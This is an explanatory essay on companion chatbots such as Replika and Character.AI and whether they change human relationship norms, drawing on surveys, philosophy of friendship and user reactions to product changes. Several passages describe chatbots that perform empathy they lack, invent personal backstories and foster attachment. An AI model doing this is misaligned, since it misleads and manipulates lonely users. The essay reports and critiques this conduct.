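# AI companions such as Replika and the norms of human relationships

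## What companion chatbots are and how a technology can change moral norms

A companion chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language and is designed or used for an ongoing personal relationship more than for tasks. Its users treat it as a friend, confidant or romantic partner. The best-known products are Replika, which the company Luka launched in 2017, and Character.AI.

Much of the debate about these products is about how they affect users, such as whether they reduce loneliness or create dependence. A separate question is how they might change relationship norms, the shared expectations about what friends, partners or family owe one another. People blame those who break these norms. For example, someone who leaves a friend's message about a death in the family unanswered for a week has broken one, and the friend may well resent it. A companion chatbot replies within seconds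 and needs nothing in return. If enough people get used to that, they may come to expect something different from each other.

### What the products offer

A new Replika user designs a character by choosing its skin tone, clothes, hobbies and personality traits, then talks to it by text, voice message or call, according to the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator. Replika advertises a long-term memory that lets the character return to what the user told it earlier and, since a rebuild in 2026, video calls with a 3D avatar. Replika's *How do I change my relationship status* lists the relationships a user can choose: friend, romantic partner, sister or brother, and mentor. Each sets a tone for the chats. "Friend" is free, while the rest require a subscription, Replika Pro, which Replika also advertises as unlocking romantic selfies and roleplay during voice calls.

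Character.AI is more open-ended, since users can write their own characters, talk to them in voice calls and pin memories for them to keep. *Character.AI Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives*, an entry on a software listing site, describes these features and lists roleplay fans and writers as the main audience. One person may therefore use the app to create interactive fiction, while another may treat a character as a boyfriend.

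Dmytro Klochko, Replika's chief executive, contrasts companions sharply with assistants in *AI isn't the problem, it just forgot real life* (2026), writing that most AI "is built for tasks, not for people". He is promoting his product, and the distinction is less clear than he suggests. ChatGPT has no menu for choosing a type of relationship, but users can give it a name, a personality and standing instructions about how to treat them, and then confide in it every evening. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, notes that people bring personal matters to ChatGPT although OpenAI markets it as a general-purpose assistant. The definition above therefore depends on use as well as design.

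### How many people use them

Replika reports more than 42 million users, which appears to count everyone who has joined since 2017. Fortune (2024) put the number at 2 million in June 2024, of whom 500,000 paid.

Better usage figures are available for Character.AI because it filed for bankruptcy. The company announced its filing on 12 October 2026 in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Its chief executive, Colin Adams, then told the court under oath that it had about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of about 120 minutes a day on the platform. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) points out that Adams did not say whether the figures date from before or after the company barred under-18s from open-ended chat, a change it began in October 2025. The service will probably survive. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section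 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names a buyer that intends to keep it running, without the accounts of under-18s, if the court approves the sale after a hearing on 7 and 8 December.

The figure in circulation for the general population is 27 percent of US adults, which The Washington Post published in September 2026. Boles repeated it as the share of Americans who take personal matters such as relationship advice, romantic chat or social connection to a chatbot. It comes from the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey that Elon University ran with help from Post staff on the questions. The pollster YouGov screened 4,031 internet-using adults in May 2026. The survey counted as an "AI companion user" anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. Six are personal (companionship when lonely, romantic chat,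 discussing feelings, sharing thoughts and experiences, personal advice, and roleplaying situations), and the seventh is amusing oneself.

In the detailed tables that Rainie and Husser (2026) published under the same title, 66 percent of the group had used AI for that last purpose, entertainment, compared with 20 percent who had used it when lonely and 9 percent for romantic chat. A person who asked ChatGPT for a limerick would therefore count as a companion user. One of these "companion users" wrote that the idea of AI being anything personal was "abhorrent to me". Boles's summary leaves out entertainment, though Newsday's story on the poll listed it among the uses.

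Multiplying through gives about 5 percent of internet-using adults who had turned to AI when lonely, and between 2 and 3 percent who had used it for romantic chat. These figures fit reasonably well with a separate survey of 5,119 adults that Pew Research Center (2026) carried out in February, in which 10 percent used chatbots for emotional support and 4 percent for companionship, as The Next Web (2026) reported. So 4 or 5 percent, which is still millions of people, is a fairer estimate for companionship than 27 percent.

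Most people in the Elon group were not using a dedicated companion app. Rainie and Husser found that 83 percent had used ChatGPT and 8 percent Character.AI, and only 1 percent used Character.AI more than any other chatbot. The questionnaire did not list Replika. These figures make it risky to treat Replika's users as typical, but they do not show which chatbot lonely or lovelorn people prefer, because the group includes people who only wanted amusement.

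### What counts as a change in morality

Philosophers use the term technomoral change for a change in people's moral beliefs and practices that a technology helps to bring about. Danaher and Sætra (2023) give the most systematic account in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*. They leave open whether what is actually good or right also changes. One can therefore ask whether Replika is altering the norms of friendship without first settling whether that would be progress or decay. They also think that ideology, institutions and material constraints shape these changes along with technology.

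Their clearest example of a completed shift is how contraception changed attitudes to sex before marriage. Some analyses put the yearly risk of pregnancy from sex without contraception above 85 percent, and they stress that this risk was one reason, but not the only one, why sex outside marriage was taboo. Cheap, effective contraception cut the risk to below 5 percent. More people then had sex before marriage, and the shame attached to it faded. Some now celebrate it as a mark of liberation. Even in countries whose dominant religion still condemns it, most people ignore the rule.

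Danaher and Sætra cite the economist Marina Adshade, who argues that some of the people who took up the new sexual freedom had children outside marriage, because they skipped contraception or it failed. As such births became common, the stigma on them weakened too. Contraception thus unintentionally helped to make unmarried parenthood respectable.

The case is persuasive because the technology removed one of the reasons for the taboo. Companion chatbots could plausibly remove a reason for one relationship norm, the duty to listen to a friend in trouble. People hold each other to this duty partly because the friend may have nobody else to talk to, but a Replika user can always talk to the chatbot.

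### Six mechanisms, applied to Replika

Danaher and Sætra distinguish six ways a technology can change moral beliefs and practices: it can add options, change the drawbacks of a choice, enable new relationships, change burdens and expectations within relationships, shift the balance of power, or change perception. Their paper is not about Replika, so most of what follows extends their scheme.

Technologies raise new moral questions by giving people new options. The mechanical ventilator made it possible to keep a body functioning after the brain had stopped, so doctors had to decide whether it was acceptable to do this to preserve organs for donation. Replika lets people talk intimately at any hour with something that is not a person. A married user must decide whether using a Replika set to "romantic partner" is an affair, a hobby or something closer to pornography. New options can also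 remove excuses. Danaher and Sætra observe that people with mobile phones are expected to explain why they were unreachable, which owners of wired telephones never had to do. Similarly, acquaintances might one day ask a lonely person why they have not tried a chatbot.

Contraception changed norms mainly by changing the consequences of people's choices, and Replika fits this pattern well. Admitting something shameful to a friend risks gossip, pity and owing a favour. In the Elon survey, 39 percent of companion users had told AI things they would not tell other people, as one would expect if confession had become less risky. Danaher and Sætra also suggest that technologies tend to reduce the immediate drawbacks of a choice and increase the later ones, as cars did by harming air quality and the climate. With a companion chatbot, the later drawback might be losing practice at dealing with people,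 or a company having one's secrets.

Scholars, including the two philosophers, disagree about whether Replika enables a new *relationship* at all. Danaher has argued that relationships with robots can have the same kind of value as those between humans. Sætra thinks love for a robot would be deficient because it would rest on power, convenience and control, whereas human love rests on mutuality and respect. Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, similarly objects that the machine only performs empathy. If it is a relationship, a further question is what a user owes the chatbot, for instance whether it is wrong to abuse it.

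Relationship norms as defined above fall most directly under the mechanism of *burdens and expectations*. When people work or live together, Danaher and Sætra write, each knows what the other expects, and they blame whoever violates those expectations. Email made people expect quick replies from colleagues, and some countries have since passed laws against demanding them outside working hours. Their other example, the washing machine, is more instructive because scholars disagree about its effect. Some argue that it freed women from housework and created an expectation that they take jobs, while others argue that it raised standards of cleanliness, so women washed more.

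Replika could also either lower or raise what people expect of their friends. A user who can complain to it at two in the morning may stop expecting a friend to pick up the phone, which would reduce the friend's burden. Alternatively, months of instant, patient replies may make the friend seem slow and self-absorbed by comparison, and the user may come to expect more. Researchers use the term "norm leakage" for the hypothesis that people carry habits learned with AI into their dealings with other people. The theory gives no reason to expect one outcome over the other.

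Danaher and Sætra's discussion of *power* draws on the sociologist Stephen Barley's study of American car sales. In the showroom, the salesperson had more power than the customer and often lied. Once customers could compare prices online and hang up the phone, sales staff became more honest. A person who can get affection from Replika may have similar leverage over a neglectful partner. But the company that runs the chatbot also has power over the user, and no one holds that position in a human friendship. In February 2023, Luka abruptly removed erotic roleplay from Replika, including for adult subscribers. Character.AI's new owner will receive adult users' chat histories along with the brand.

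*Perception* is the vaguest of the six. In an example from the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, obstetric ultrasound led parents to see a foetus as a separate being and a possible patient. Sætra coined the word "robotomorphy" for seeing humans as robot-like, the reverse of anthropomorphism. One respondent in the Elon survey came close to this by treating AI as the standard for people, writing that AI is what people would be "if they were more happy and adjusted and less flawed". This is a single remark, so it doesn't show how common the attitude is.

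Almost any technology could be fitted to all six mechanisms, as Danaher and Sætra themselves do with the smartphone, and they do not claim that any mechanism matters more than the others. The scheme is therefore useful for generating hypotheses about Replika, but not for determining which of them are true.

### Whether "friend" can cover a chatbot

In *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, a reply to Danaher and Sætra, Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink (2025) argue that moral concepts shape the effects of a technology, a process they call conceptual mediation. For example, the ventilator created a puzzling case, a breathing body with a dead brain, but its moral implications became definite only in combination with the concept of "brain death". The researchers class this as a second-order mediation, which acts on the changes in decisions, relationships and perception that Danaher and Sætra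 describe.

Hopster and colleagues take their examples from medicine, but their argument applies easily to companion chatbots. The norms that apply to the same conduct depend on what we call the chatbot. If a Replika counts as a partner, then a husband's nightly conversations with one are a betrayal, and a company that deletes it has done something worse than discontinue a product. Neither follows if it is a game or a diary. Luka, Replika's maker, includes a menu that invites users to classify the chatbot as a friend or a romantic partner, though no one has settled whether those concepts apply.

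Users also disagree about whether AI is a friend. When asked whether they considered it one, 31 percent of the Elon group said yes, 53 percent said no and 15 percent said it was more complicated. When Rainie and Husser asked the same people to choose a description of the relationship, only 17 percent picked "somewhat like a friend or confidante", while 45 percent called it just a tool and 38 percent mostly a tool with some friendly conversation. The change in wording nearly halved the share who described AI as a friend. I think many people are using "friend" loosely to describe something unfamiliar, and that surveys which count "friendships" with AI partly measure this loose use of the word.

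*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, a 2025 paper by Brian Earp and colleagues, analyses relationships by their functions rather than their labels. It starts from the idea that human relationships serve four cooperative functions (care, transaction, hierarchy and mating), and that norms prescribe a different mix of these for each relationship. For example, a boss may give an employee orders, but not vice versa. Siblings owe each other care but should not keep a strict account of favours. In earlier work, Earp's group asked Americans how far various relationships ought to serve each function. Their answers predicted how wrong other people would judge particular acts within those relationships.

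The proposal is to examine AI role by role in the same way, asking which of these norms people apply to an AI assistant, tutor, therapist or romantic partner, and which they should apply. This is more informative than asking whether AI is a friend. A user might expect care from a Replika, feel no duty to care for it in return, and accept the monthly fee as proper, although a human friend who charged one would cause outrage. Such a user applies only some of the norms of friendship to the chatbot. But knowing which norms people apply to AI would not show whether they have begun to apply different norms to each other.

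### Three levels of evidence

A norm shift could appear in what users do with chatbots, what they expect of other people, and what the wider public approves or disapproves of. In the contraception case, both practice and public judgment changed, so that shift can be called complete.

Most of the figures above describe what users do. This kind of evidence is plentiful, but it is the weakest evidence that a norm has changed, because people can talk to Replika every night and still hold their friends to the same standards as before.

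The most important change to look for is in what users expect of other people. The Imagining the Digital Future Center found that 20 percent of companion users considered AI at times more reliable than friends or family, and that 11 percent would rather talk to AI than to them, while 59 percent preferred the humans. These findings show comparisons and preferences, which are easy to mistake for changed expectations. Someone may find a chatbot more reliable than a brother and think no worse of the brother. A norm would have changed if users blamed a friend for a slow reply, or excused one for not listening, more readily than they did before they had a companion. Comparing users with non-users at one point in time couldn't establish this, because people who already felt let down by their friends may be more likely to download the app.

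Public opinion about companion chatbots can change independently of users' own opinions. Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, reports for Pew that more Americans think chatbots hurt than help people who use them for social and mental health support. Believing that chatbots hurt their users is different from blaming those users, just as many people think smoking is harmful without thinking that a smoker has wronged anyone. Surveys would reveal more about moral norms if they asked whether people condemn a husband for keeping a romantic Replika, or a daughter for leaving her widowed father with one for company, and tracked the answers over the years.

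## Arguments about intimacy, authenticity and emotional labour

The best-known claim that companion machines change what people expect of each other comes from Sherry Turkle, who made it about robots more than a decade before ChatGPT. Her book *Alone Together* (2011) drew on years of fieldwork in which she gave sociable robots to children and to older people, some of them in nursing homes, and watched what they did with them. The machines were simple. They included Furby, a furry toy that seemed to learn English from its owner, and Paro, a robotic seal that responded to stroking and to voices. Turkle concluded that people grew attached to these objects largely because the objects seemed to need them. "We nurture what we love, and we love what we nurture," she told the Harvard Gazette's Laine Perfas (2026), in *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What’s the harm?*

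One woman in a nursing home, whose son had broken off contact with her, decided that the robot seal Paro was sad too, and stroked and comforted it. Turkle did not doubt that this made the woman feel better, but she objected that the woman had told her troubles to something that understood none of them.

Turkle used the phrase "the robotic moment" for people's readiness to accept robots as friends, confidants and even romantic partners. People could be ready before robots were capable of filling these roles well. Children had stopped asking whether a robot was really alive and asked whether it was "alive enough" for a particular job, such as keeping someone company. A graduate student was just as practical, telling Turkle that she would swap her boyfriend for a sophisticated robot if it produced "caring behavior". Turkle thought such people had come to accept the performance of care as care.

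### Turkle's prediction about chatbots

In *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), Turkle extends the argument to chatbots. According to MIT's summary of the book, people who talk to them as friends or therapists begin to think that "pretend empathy is empathy enough". Pretend empathy is her term for a machine performing empathy without feeling it. The summary also says that nearly a third of US adults rely on AI for companionship and emotional support. That is roughly three times the share Pew found using chatbots for emotional support. Her argument does not depend on the higher figure, but it is less urgent if fewer people rely on AI in this way.

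Unlike Furby, chatbots talk, and they talk in the first person, which Turkle described to Laine Perfas as their "original sin". She said that there is no "I" there, and that ChatGPT does not care whether someone goes off to cook pasta or to die, even after the best conversation of that person's life.

In *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are*, an interview with the Truthout podcast host Hayes (2026), Turkle predicts a change in norms: "We start to judge our human interactions by what the chatbot can deliver." If she is right, a tired friend who changes the subject will seem to have let someone down, when before they would only have seemed tired. She also thinks that talking to machines gives people no practice in getting along with each other. This is a separate claim about skill, because a man can be out of practice at apologising and still believe that he owes his wife an apology.

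Interviews are good evidence that people make the comparison Turkle describes. The graduate student made it, and so did some early Replika users. Scientific American reports that several of their Reddit posts called the chatbot better than real friends because it listened and did not judge. But interviews cannot show how common this is, and they are poor evidence that the machine caused it. The graduate student did not own a caring robot. Her boyfriend had disappointed her, and she used the idea of a robot to express that. Testing the prediction requires a before-and-after comparison, and some researchers have begun running relevant experiments.

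### Whether consistent behaviour is enough

John Danaher rejects Turkle's starting point, that a performance of friendship falls short of the real thing. He argued in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019) that robots can plausibly be "virtue friends", the kind Aristotle valued most, who share values and make each other better people. In an earlier essay on the website of the IEET, a technology think tank, he answered the objection that a robot has no inner life and so cannot share anyone's values or present itself honestly. He replied that nobody has access to a human friend's inner life either, and that "all we ever have to go on is their performance". If a robot performed as well as a person, we would have the same grounds for calling it a friend. He conceded that the robots of the time did not perform that well. Chatbots now come far closer, at least in conversation.

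This reply wrongly infers what friendship is from how we know about it. A doctor learns about a headache from what the patient says, but the headache is distinct from the patient's report of it. Lott and Hasselberger (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, describe a vet who treats animals well purely for the money and would harm them if that paid better. If you found out that a close friend had always regarded you in that way, you would stop thinking of her as a friend, even though everything she had done for you would be the same. Danaher could answer that you would only find out through further behaviour, such as a letter or a slip of the tongue. Replika users, however, have nothing left to find out, because they can know from the start that nobody is behind the messages.

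In *Friends are not “electric” (characters)*, Coggins (2025) disputes the argument that a robot that acts well enough is a friend because human friends are acting too. Defenders of this argument rely on Erving Goffman, who compared everyday social life to acting, as when a waiter smiles at a customer he dislikes. Coggins draws on the same sociology to reply that people make friends by dropping the act. For example, a gay man who passes as straight at his office decides to tell one trusted colleague the truth. The risk of discrimination he takes is part of what makes this an invitation to friendship. A robot cannot issue this invitation because nothing has ever happened to it. Replika can make up a story about a lonely childhood, but it risks nothing by telling it.

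Coggins's claim that every friendship requires such disclosure may be too strong. Two friends who have played chess together every week for twenty years might know very little about each other's lives. The argument is much stronger against products like Replika, which are meant for swapping confidences.

Henrik Sætra makes the equivalent objection about love, that affection for a robot is deficient because it isn't mutual. His *Loving robots changing love* (2021) also asks whether such robots could change what people understand by love, which he treats as cultural and malleable. *Online dating and love robots*, a speculative book chapter, suggests one way this might happen. If partners become easy enough to replace, "making things work" may come to seem as outdated as having a kettle repaired. This prediction is useful because it concerns a specific norm that many people hold, that partners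 owe each other some effort before they give up. A survey could test whether users of romantic companions are more willing than others to excuse someone who leaves after the first serious row.

### Whether a person can be a friend to a chatbot

Most of this debate is about whether a machine can care about a person. Lott and Hasselberger argue instead that a person cannot care about a chatbot in the way friends care about each other. Friends want each other to do well for the other's sake, which makes sense only if the other has a good of its own. A camel has one, because it can be healthy or sick whether or not anybody wants to ride it. Sand in the fuel line is bad for a car only because people want cars to run. Lott and Hasselberger argue that a chatbot, like a car, has no good of its own.

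Lott and Hasselberger reject the objection that Replika users love the character and not the software. They imagine Lamentbot, a product that plays a person in despair so that trainee therapists can practise on it. If a virus made the character cheerful, the product would be broken. The character's moods serve the customer as much as the code does, and the same is true of a Replika that always acts pleased to see its user.

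Lott and Hasselberger accept that animals bred as companions are not mere tools, so their argument against chatbots cannot rest simply on a company having designed them for a purpose. Farmers bred sheepdogs for a job, but a sheepdog still has a good of its own because it is alive and can suffer. The argument must therefore depend on chatbots having no life or experience of their own. Lott and Hasselberger limit their claim to existing systems, but anyone who thinks those systems might have experiences will not accept it.

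Ryland (2021), in *It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It*, proposes a less demanding standard, on which friendship comes in degrees. Mutual good will is essential, while empathy, equality, shared activities and other features are optional but make a friendship stronger. A colleague one sees only at work and for drinks afterwards is a weaker friend than someone known since childhood, but still a real one. Ryland thinks that people can already have weak friendships with social robots, and that these are worth having, for instance for people isolated by a pandemic.

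It is difficult to show that robots have good will. Ryland's evidence is that their designers program them not to harm people, but Lott and Hasselberger point out that this does not show that robots care about anyone. A childproof medicine bottle is also designed to prevent harm, and it has no good will. *Human-AI friendship* treats the feelings of friends as only a proxy for what matters, and its criteria are instead mutual positive intentions and mostly rewarding interactions. This raises a similar problem, since one can question whether a chatbot has any intentions towards its user.

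Ryland's claim about value can hold even if the word "friend" is dropped. Valerie Tiberius, a philosopher of well-being, says in the University of Minnesota's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?* that chatbots cannot be ideal friends because they do not care about us. But she thinks they can be fun, give useful advice and help some people converse better with their human friends. Danaher similarly argues, as a fallback, that a robot can be a friend for pleasure or usefulness even if it cannot be one in the highest sense. The two sides are therefore closer on what Replika can do for a lonely person than their arguments about friendship suggest.

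### Users who know the companion is a machine

Coggins traces the objection that robot companions deceive people to a 2006 paper on aged care by Robert and Linda Sparrow. They argued that an older person who thinks a robot enjoys her company has a false belief, and that carers who humour her take part in a lie. This objection is serious when the user is a small child or has dementia, but it has much less force against the typical adult user. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), which combined a survey of 204 heavy users of Replika and ChatGPT with 30 interviews, found people who felt attached to a chatbot while denying that it had "real" human qualities. In the doctoral thesis *Can humans be friends with social robots?*, Hornsby (2025) says that users who believe they are friends with a robot are deluded, while those who only imagine it are playing make-believe. Hornsby thinks neither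 is inherently bad, though both are worth less than human friendship.

People can become emotionally involved with a chatbot even when they know it is not a person. *How Computers Reprogrammed Our Inner Lives* (So, 2026) describes how Turkle's research associate fed Turkle's memoir into ChatGPT and told it to play Turkle's mother, Harriet, who died in 1968. Turkle found the replies sentimental and full of clichés, and she knew that nobody was there. She still could not look away, and she asked "Harriet" why she had left Turkle's father. If this can happen to someone who has studied the subject for decades, a notice saying "I am an AI" will probably do little to stop people becoming attached.

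Lott and Hasselberger's argument applies only to users who know that a Replika cannot be happy or ill. A user who is mistaken about this can intelligibly worry about the Replika for its own sake, and so, oddly, comes closer to behaving as a friend than a user who knows the truth.

In *AI and the Degradation of the Human Capacity for Friendship*, Helton (2026) argues that people who relate to a chatbot as if each cared about the other, whether or not they believe it, are trying to use their capacity for friendship, and that the chatbot's nature guarantees they will fail. Helton considers this bad in itself, just as blocking someone's way on the pavement is bad even if they can still walk elsewhere, but allows that relief from loneliness may outweigh it.

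In a comment on the post, Luke Roelofs objects that someone who ties their own legs together, perhaps for a comedy act, has suffered no wrong. Likewise, a user does not seem to have been thwarted if they know that the chatbot can't be a friend, want only to feel less lonely, and succeed. This objection looks right, and Helton's argument works best for people who keep hoping that the chatbot will care about them. Roelofs still suspects some damage, but would look for it in the decline of social skills.

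Turkle's prediction applies even to users who know that Replika is software. A woman can know this and still, after a year of using it, find her sister impatient. In his IEET essay, Danaher considered a similar worry, that people used to getting pleasure or usefulness from robots would take a shallower attitude to their human friends. He thought it overstated, and suggested that treating robots kindly might instead train people's empathy. Neither outcome follows from the nature of friendship, so philosophers cannot settle the question by argument.

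### Emotional labour and the washing machine

The sociologist Arlie Hochschild introduced the term "emotional labour" in *The Managed Heart* (1983), which drew on her study of flight attendants. The term means the work of managing one's own feelings to produce a feeling in someone else, as when an attendant suppresses her irritation so that a rude passenger feels welcome. Hochschild used it for paid work, but many people now also use it for unpaid effort, such as listening to a friend's troubles after a long day.

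Replika does no emotional labour because it has no irritation to suppress. But it can still make a person feel heard, which is the purpose of that labour, much as a washing machine cleans shirts without anyone scrubbing them.

There are two accounts that Danaher and Sætra do not reject. In the economist Jeremy Greenwood's account, women were freed for careers, and those who stayed at home then seemed not to be doing their share. In Constance Shehan and Amanda Moras's sceptical account, standards of cleanliness rose. In both accounts, the time saved did not simply become rest.

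A man who rings his sister every evening to talk about his divorce might start discussing some of it with Replika instead, which would shorten the calls and give her more free time. By Greenwood's reasoning, the family might then expect her to spend that time looking after their father. The sceptical account could also hold in the same family, if the brother notices that Replika never shows impatience and begins to resent his sister's.

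The comparison with the washing machine fails in two ways, both to the sister's disadvantage. A woman who bought a washing machine was usually the one who did the washing, whereas the person who gets Replika is the one who wants a listener, and the person who used to listen may not even know. The sister has no say in the standard her brother learns from it. A shirt is also equally clean whoever washes it, but the brother's calls both calmed him and let his sister know what was going on in his life and that he trusted her. If Coggins is right that people become friends through such disclosures, Replika removes some of the siblings' closeness along with the chore of listening.

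Danaher is more hopeful about care for older people. He suggests that if a robot takes over some of the help a dependent person needs, that person and their relatives can meet on more equal terms. This is plausible for lifting or reminders about medicine, but less so when the help is company.

### Undemanding partners and demanding ones

Holdier and Weirich, in *AI Romance and Misogyny*, make a feminist case against romantic chatbots. Their central idea is "relational invulnerability", which means that the user can never face rejection. The chatbot does not lose interest or get tired. The user decides what it is like, including whether it is a friend or a lover, and can complain to customer service if it disappoints. Since most of these partners are feminine and most of the users are men, they argue, the products present women as things that men can own, customise and replace. They say this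 promotes norms under which treating women that way is desirable.

When Holdier and Weirich say that the products "promote" a norm, they mean that the products express and endorse it, which is a different kind of claim from Turkle's prediction. They compare the products to racist propaganda, which wrongs the people it caricatures even if nobody who sees it acts on it. They say that researchers have not established whether romantic chatbots make users more misogynistic, and that their argument does not depend on the answer. The argument therefore leaves open whether any user has come to expect more obedience from women.

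Luka advertised Replika as a friend without "judgment, drama, or social anxiety", but some users felt that it had needs and emotions of its own, which they had to look after. *Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues, 2022) calls this role-taking. The study analysed 582 posts about mental health that 500 users had made on Replika's Reddit forum between 2017 and 2021. It argues that role-taking sets dependence on Replika apart from other technology dependence and makes it resemble an unhealthy relationship with a person. Role-taking often led people to use the app more, even when doing so distressed them.

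These users were doing unpaid emotional labour for a machine. The posts cannot show how many Replika users feel this way, because Laestadius and colleagues found them by searching for words such as "depressed", "lonely" and "suicidal". Negative experiences outnumbered positive ones by 218 posts to 144, but this may reflect the search terms more than Replika itself. Still, the finding complicates both Turkle's account and the feminist one. Turkle expects people to apply the chatbot's standards to their friends, but these users felt the duties of friendship towards the chatbot, as the woman in the nursing home did with Paro. A man who feels guilty about neglecting his Replika is also unlikely to be learning from it that partners make no demands, even though he can delete it at any time.

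## How users reacted when their companions were changed

A company that runs a companion chatbot can change it for every user overnight. When companies have done this, thousands of users have written about it in public. Researchers treat these episodes as natural experiments, since they can compare users before and after a change they didn't arrange. The episodes give a better idea of how much users care about their companions than interviews do, but it is harder to tell what they reveal about norms.

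### The removal of erotic roleplay from Replika

On 3 February 2023, after reports that children could get to sexual material on the app, Italy's data protection regulator banned Replika from using the personal data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. Replika's developer, Luka, had 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide revenue, according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024). Luka tightened its age checks. It also removed erotic roleplay (ERP), a paid feature for sexual conversation, in every country without telling users.

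Users learned of the change when their chatbots began answering sexual advances with lines such as "let's change the subject". Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker in Denver, had "married" his Replika, Lily Rose, in the app. He told the Reuters reporter Tong that she had become "a shell of her former self" (*What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*). Another user said the company had "lobotomized" his Replika. Moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

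Eugenia Kuyda, then Replika's chief executive, told Tong that the Italian order had nothing to do with the change and that the company had never promised adult content. Artem Rodichev, Replika's former head of AI, said that the company had put more emphasis on sexual roleplay once it realised that this sold subscriptions. Kuyda disputed that. De Freitas and colleagues treat the removal as a response to the regulator, which the timing makes plausible.

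On 24 March, Luka let anyone who had joined before 1 February go back to the old version, which allowed erotic roleplay. Kuyda said the only way to make up for users' loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". Less than a week earlier, Reuters had published her comment that the company had never meant users to get so involved. In 2025 the Italian regulator fined Luka €5 million, and Boles reported in September 2026 that Italy still banned the app.

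### How close users felt, and what they wrote

De Freitas and colleagues ran two surveys on how much Replika matters to its users. In the first, 101 people from Replika's Reddit forums rated eight relationships, including those with a stranger, a close friend and a close relative. They rated how close each was, how satisfied they were with it, and whether they could count on the other "when things go wrong". Replika scored higher than the close friend on all three measures and lower than the relative.

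In the second survey, 120 users imagined that Replika and six other things in their lives had ceased to exist, and rated how much they would mourn each on a 100-point scale. Replika scored 64, a favourite game character 55 and a favourite brand 47. Only a pet scored higher than Replika, at 75. Users expected to be about as disappointed at losing a favourite app or car as at losing Replika, so the mourning score seems to measure more than annoyance at losing a good product.

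These users were devoted and perhaps unusual. The first group felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, so the researchers suspected that its members were more reclusive than most people. Replika's chief executive helped recruit the second group, which was on average about 20 years older than the first. Because the two groups differed so much, it is hard to know what a typical user would say. A high score for Replika also does not mean that users had come to think less of their friends.

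To study the removal itself, De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. Posts with phrases that suggest mental health problems, such as "I feel alone", rose from 4 to 63. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321.

The share of negative posts by Replika users rose by 11 percentage points after the removal of erotic role-play (ERP) in February 2023. The researchers checked whether users are gloomier every February or complain about every update, and found that neither explains the rise. The share fell by 1 point around the same date in 2022, and by 4 points after another update, "Ask Replika", in June 2023.

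The mix of people posting may have changed, because the number of posts per day quadrupled and some people may have come only to complain. But the researchers read 100 of the posts that their software had labelled sad. In 60 of them, the user connected the sadness to changes in their Replika, and in the other 40 to having lost it. The removal therefore probably did upset many of the people who posted.

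In a 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, De Freitas's team compared this episode with the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which many ChatGPT users had found warm. Boles reports that they analysed 54,861 posts from the 30 days before and after each change. The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 percent for Replika and from 20 to 33 percent for ChatGPT. The preprint's daily counts imply a smaller rise for Replika, from about 25 to 38 percent. The two analyses cover different sets of posts, so the size of the rise is less certain than its direction.

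Boles connects the stronger reaction among Replika users with the app's focus on intimacy. That may be right, but Luka also took away something people had paid for, and it gave no warning, whereas OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance.

Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20 percent for Replika and 15 percent for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health. De Freitas stressed to Boles that these mentions are not diagnoses. He also said that Reddit users choose to be there, are more likely to be heavy users, and probably react more strongly than the average person. For comparison with the general public, Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) reports a survey of Americans and Britons in which fewer than 10 percent of 25- to 34-year-olds felt an emotional bond with an AI system, and no other age group reported a higher rate.

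### Why a changed companion can seem like someone else

Users of both products wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". De Freitas and colleagues call this identity discontinuity, a user's perception that the companion is no longer the same individual after a change. They draw on earlier experiments in which people relied mainly on moral character and personality, and less on memory, to judge whether someone was still the same person. On this view, a Replika that has turned cold will seem like a different individual even if it can still give the name of the user's dog.

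In one experiment, researchers asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update to their companion. When the update made the companion cold and rejecting, users rated their expected mourning at 51 out of 100, compared with 8 when it changed nothing. The rating for the cold companion fell to 39 if users could return to the old version. The updates were imagined, but the researchers assigned them at random, so the differences between groups are not due to some users already being angry.

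Another experiment, with 302 users, tested reactions to improvements. Users who imagined that their companion had become better at understanding language rated their expected mourning at 21. Those who imagined that it could now talk to thousands more people and was deeply in love with over 600 of them rated it at 40. With no change, the rating was 14. A technical improvement can therefore feel like a loss if it affects how the user understands the relationship.

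In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) read about 800 posts from five Reddit forums and found that many users saw the companion as separate from the software that ran it. These users believed the companion was still there and the company was hurting it or keeping it from them. Some exported their chat logs and tried to revive the character on another service, which one user called partial "reincarnation".

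Other users thought such a move was impossible. A GPT-4o user whose companion was called Rui wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Lai (2026) quotes the post in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, a study of the #Keep4o protests.

### Grief without a diagnosis

This grief does not prove that users were attached to their companions in the psychological sense, or addicted to them. Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues reviewed 12 studies in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* and concluded that the evidence is not enough to show either. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) explains the standard they used for attachment. In attachment theory, a person wants to stay close to an attachment figure, turns to it when distressed, uses it as a secure base from which to explore the world, and suffers when separated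 from it.

The protests are good evidence of the last of these. There are also signs of the second, such as a #Keep4o user calling the model "my safe haven". But the posts are weak evidence that a companion serves as a secure base, for example by giving a shy person the confidence to join a choir.

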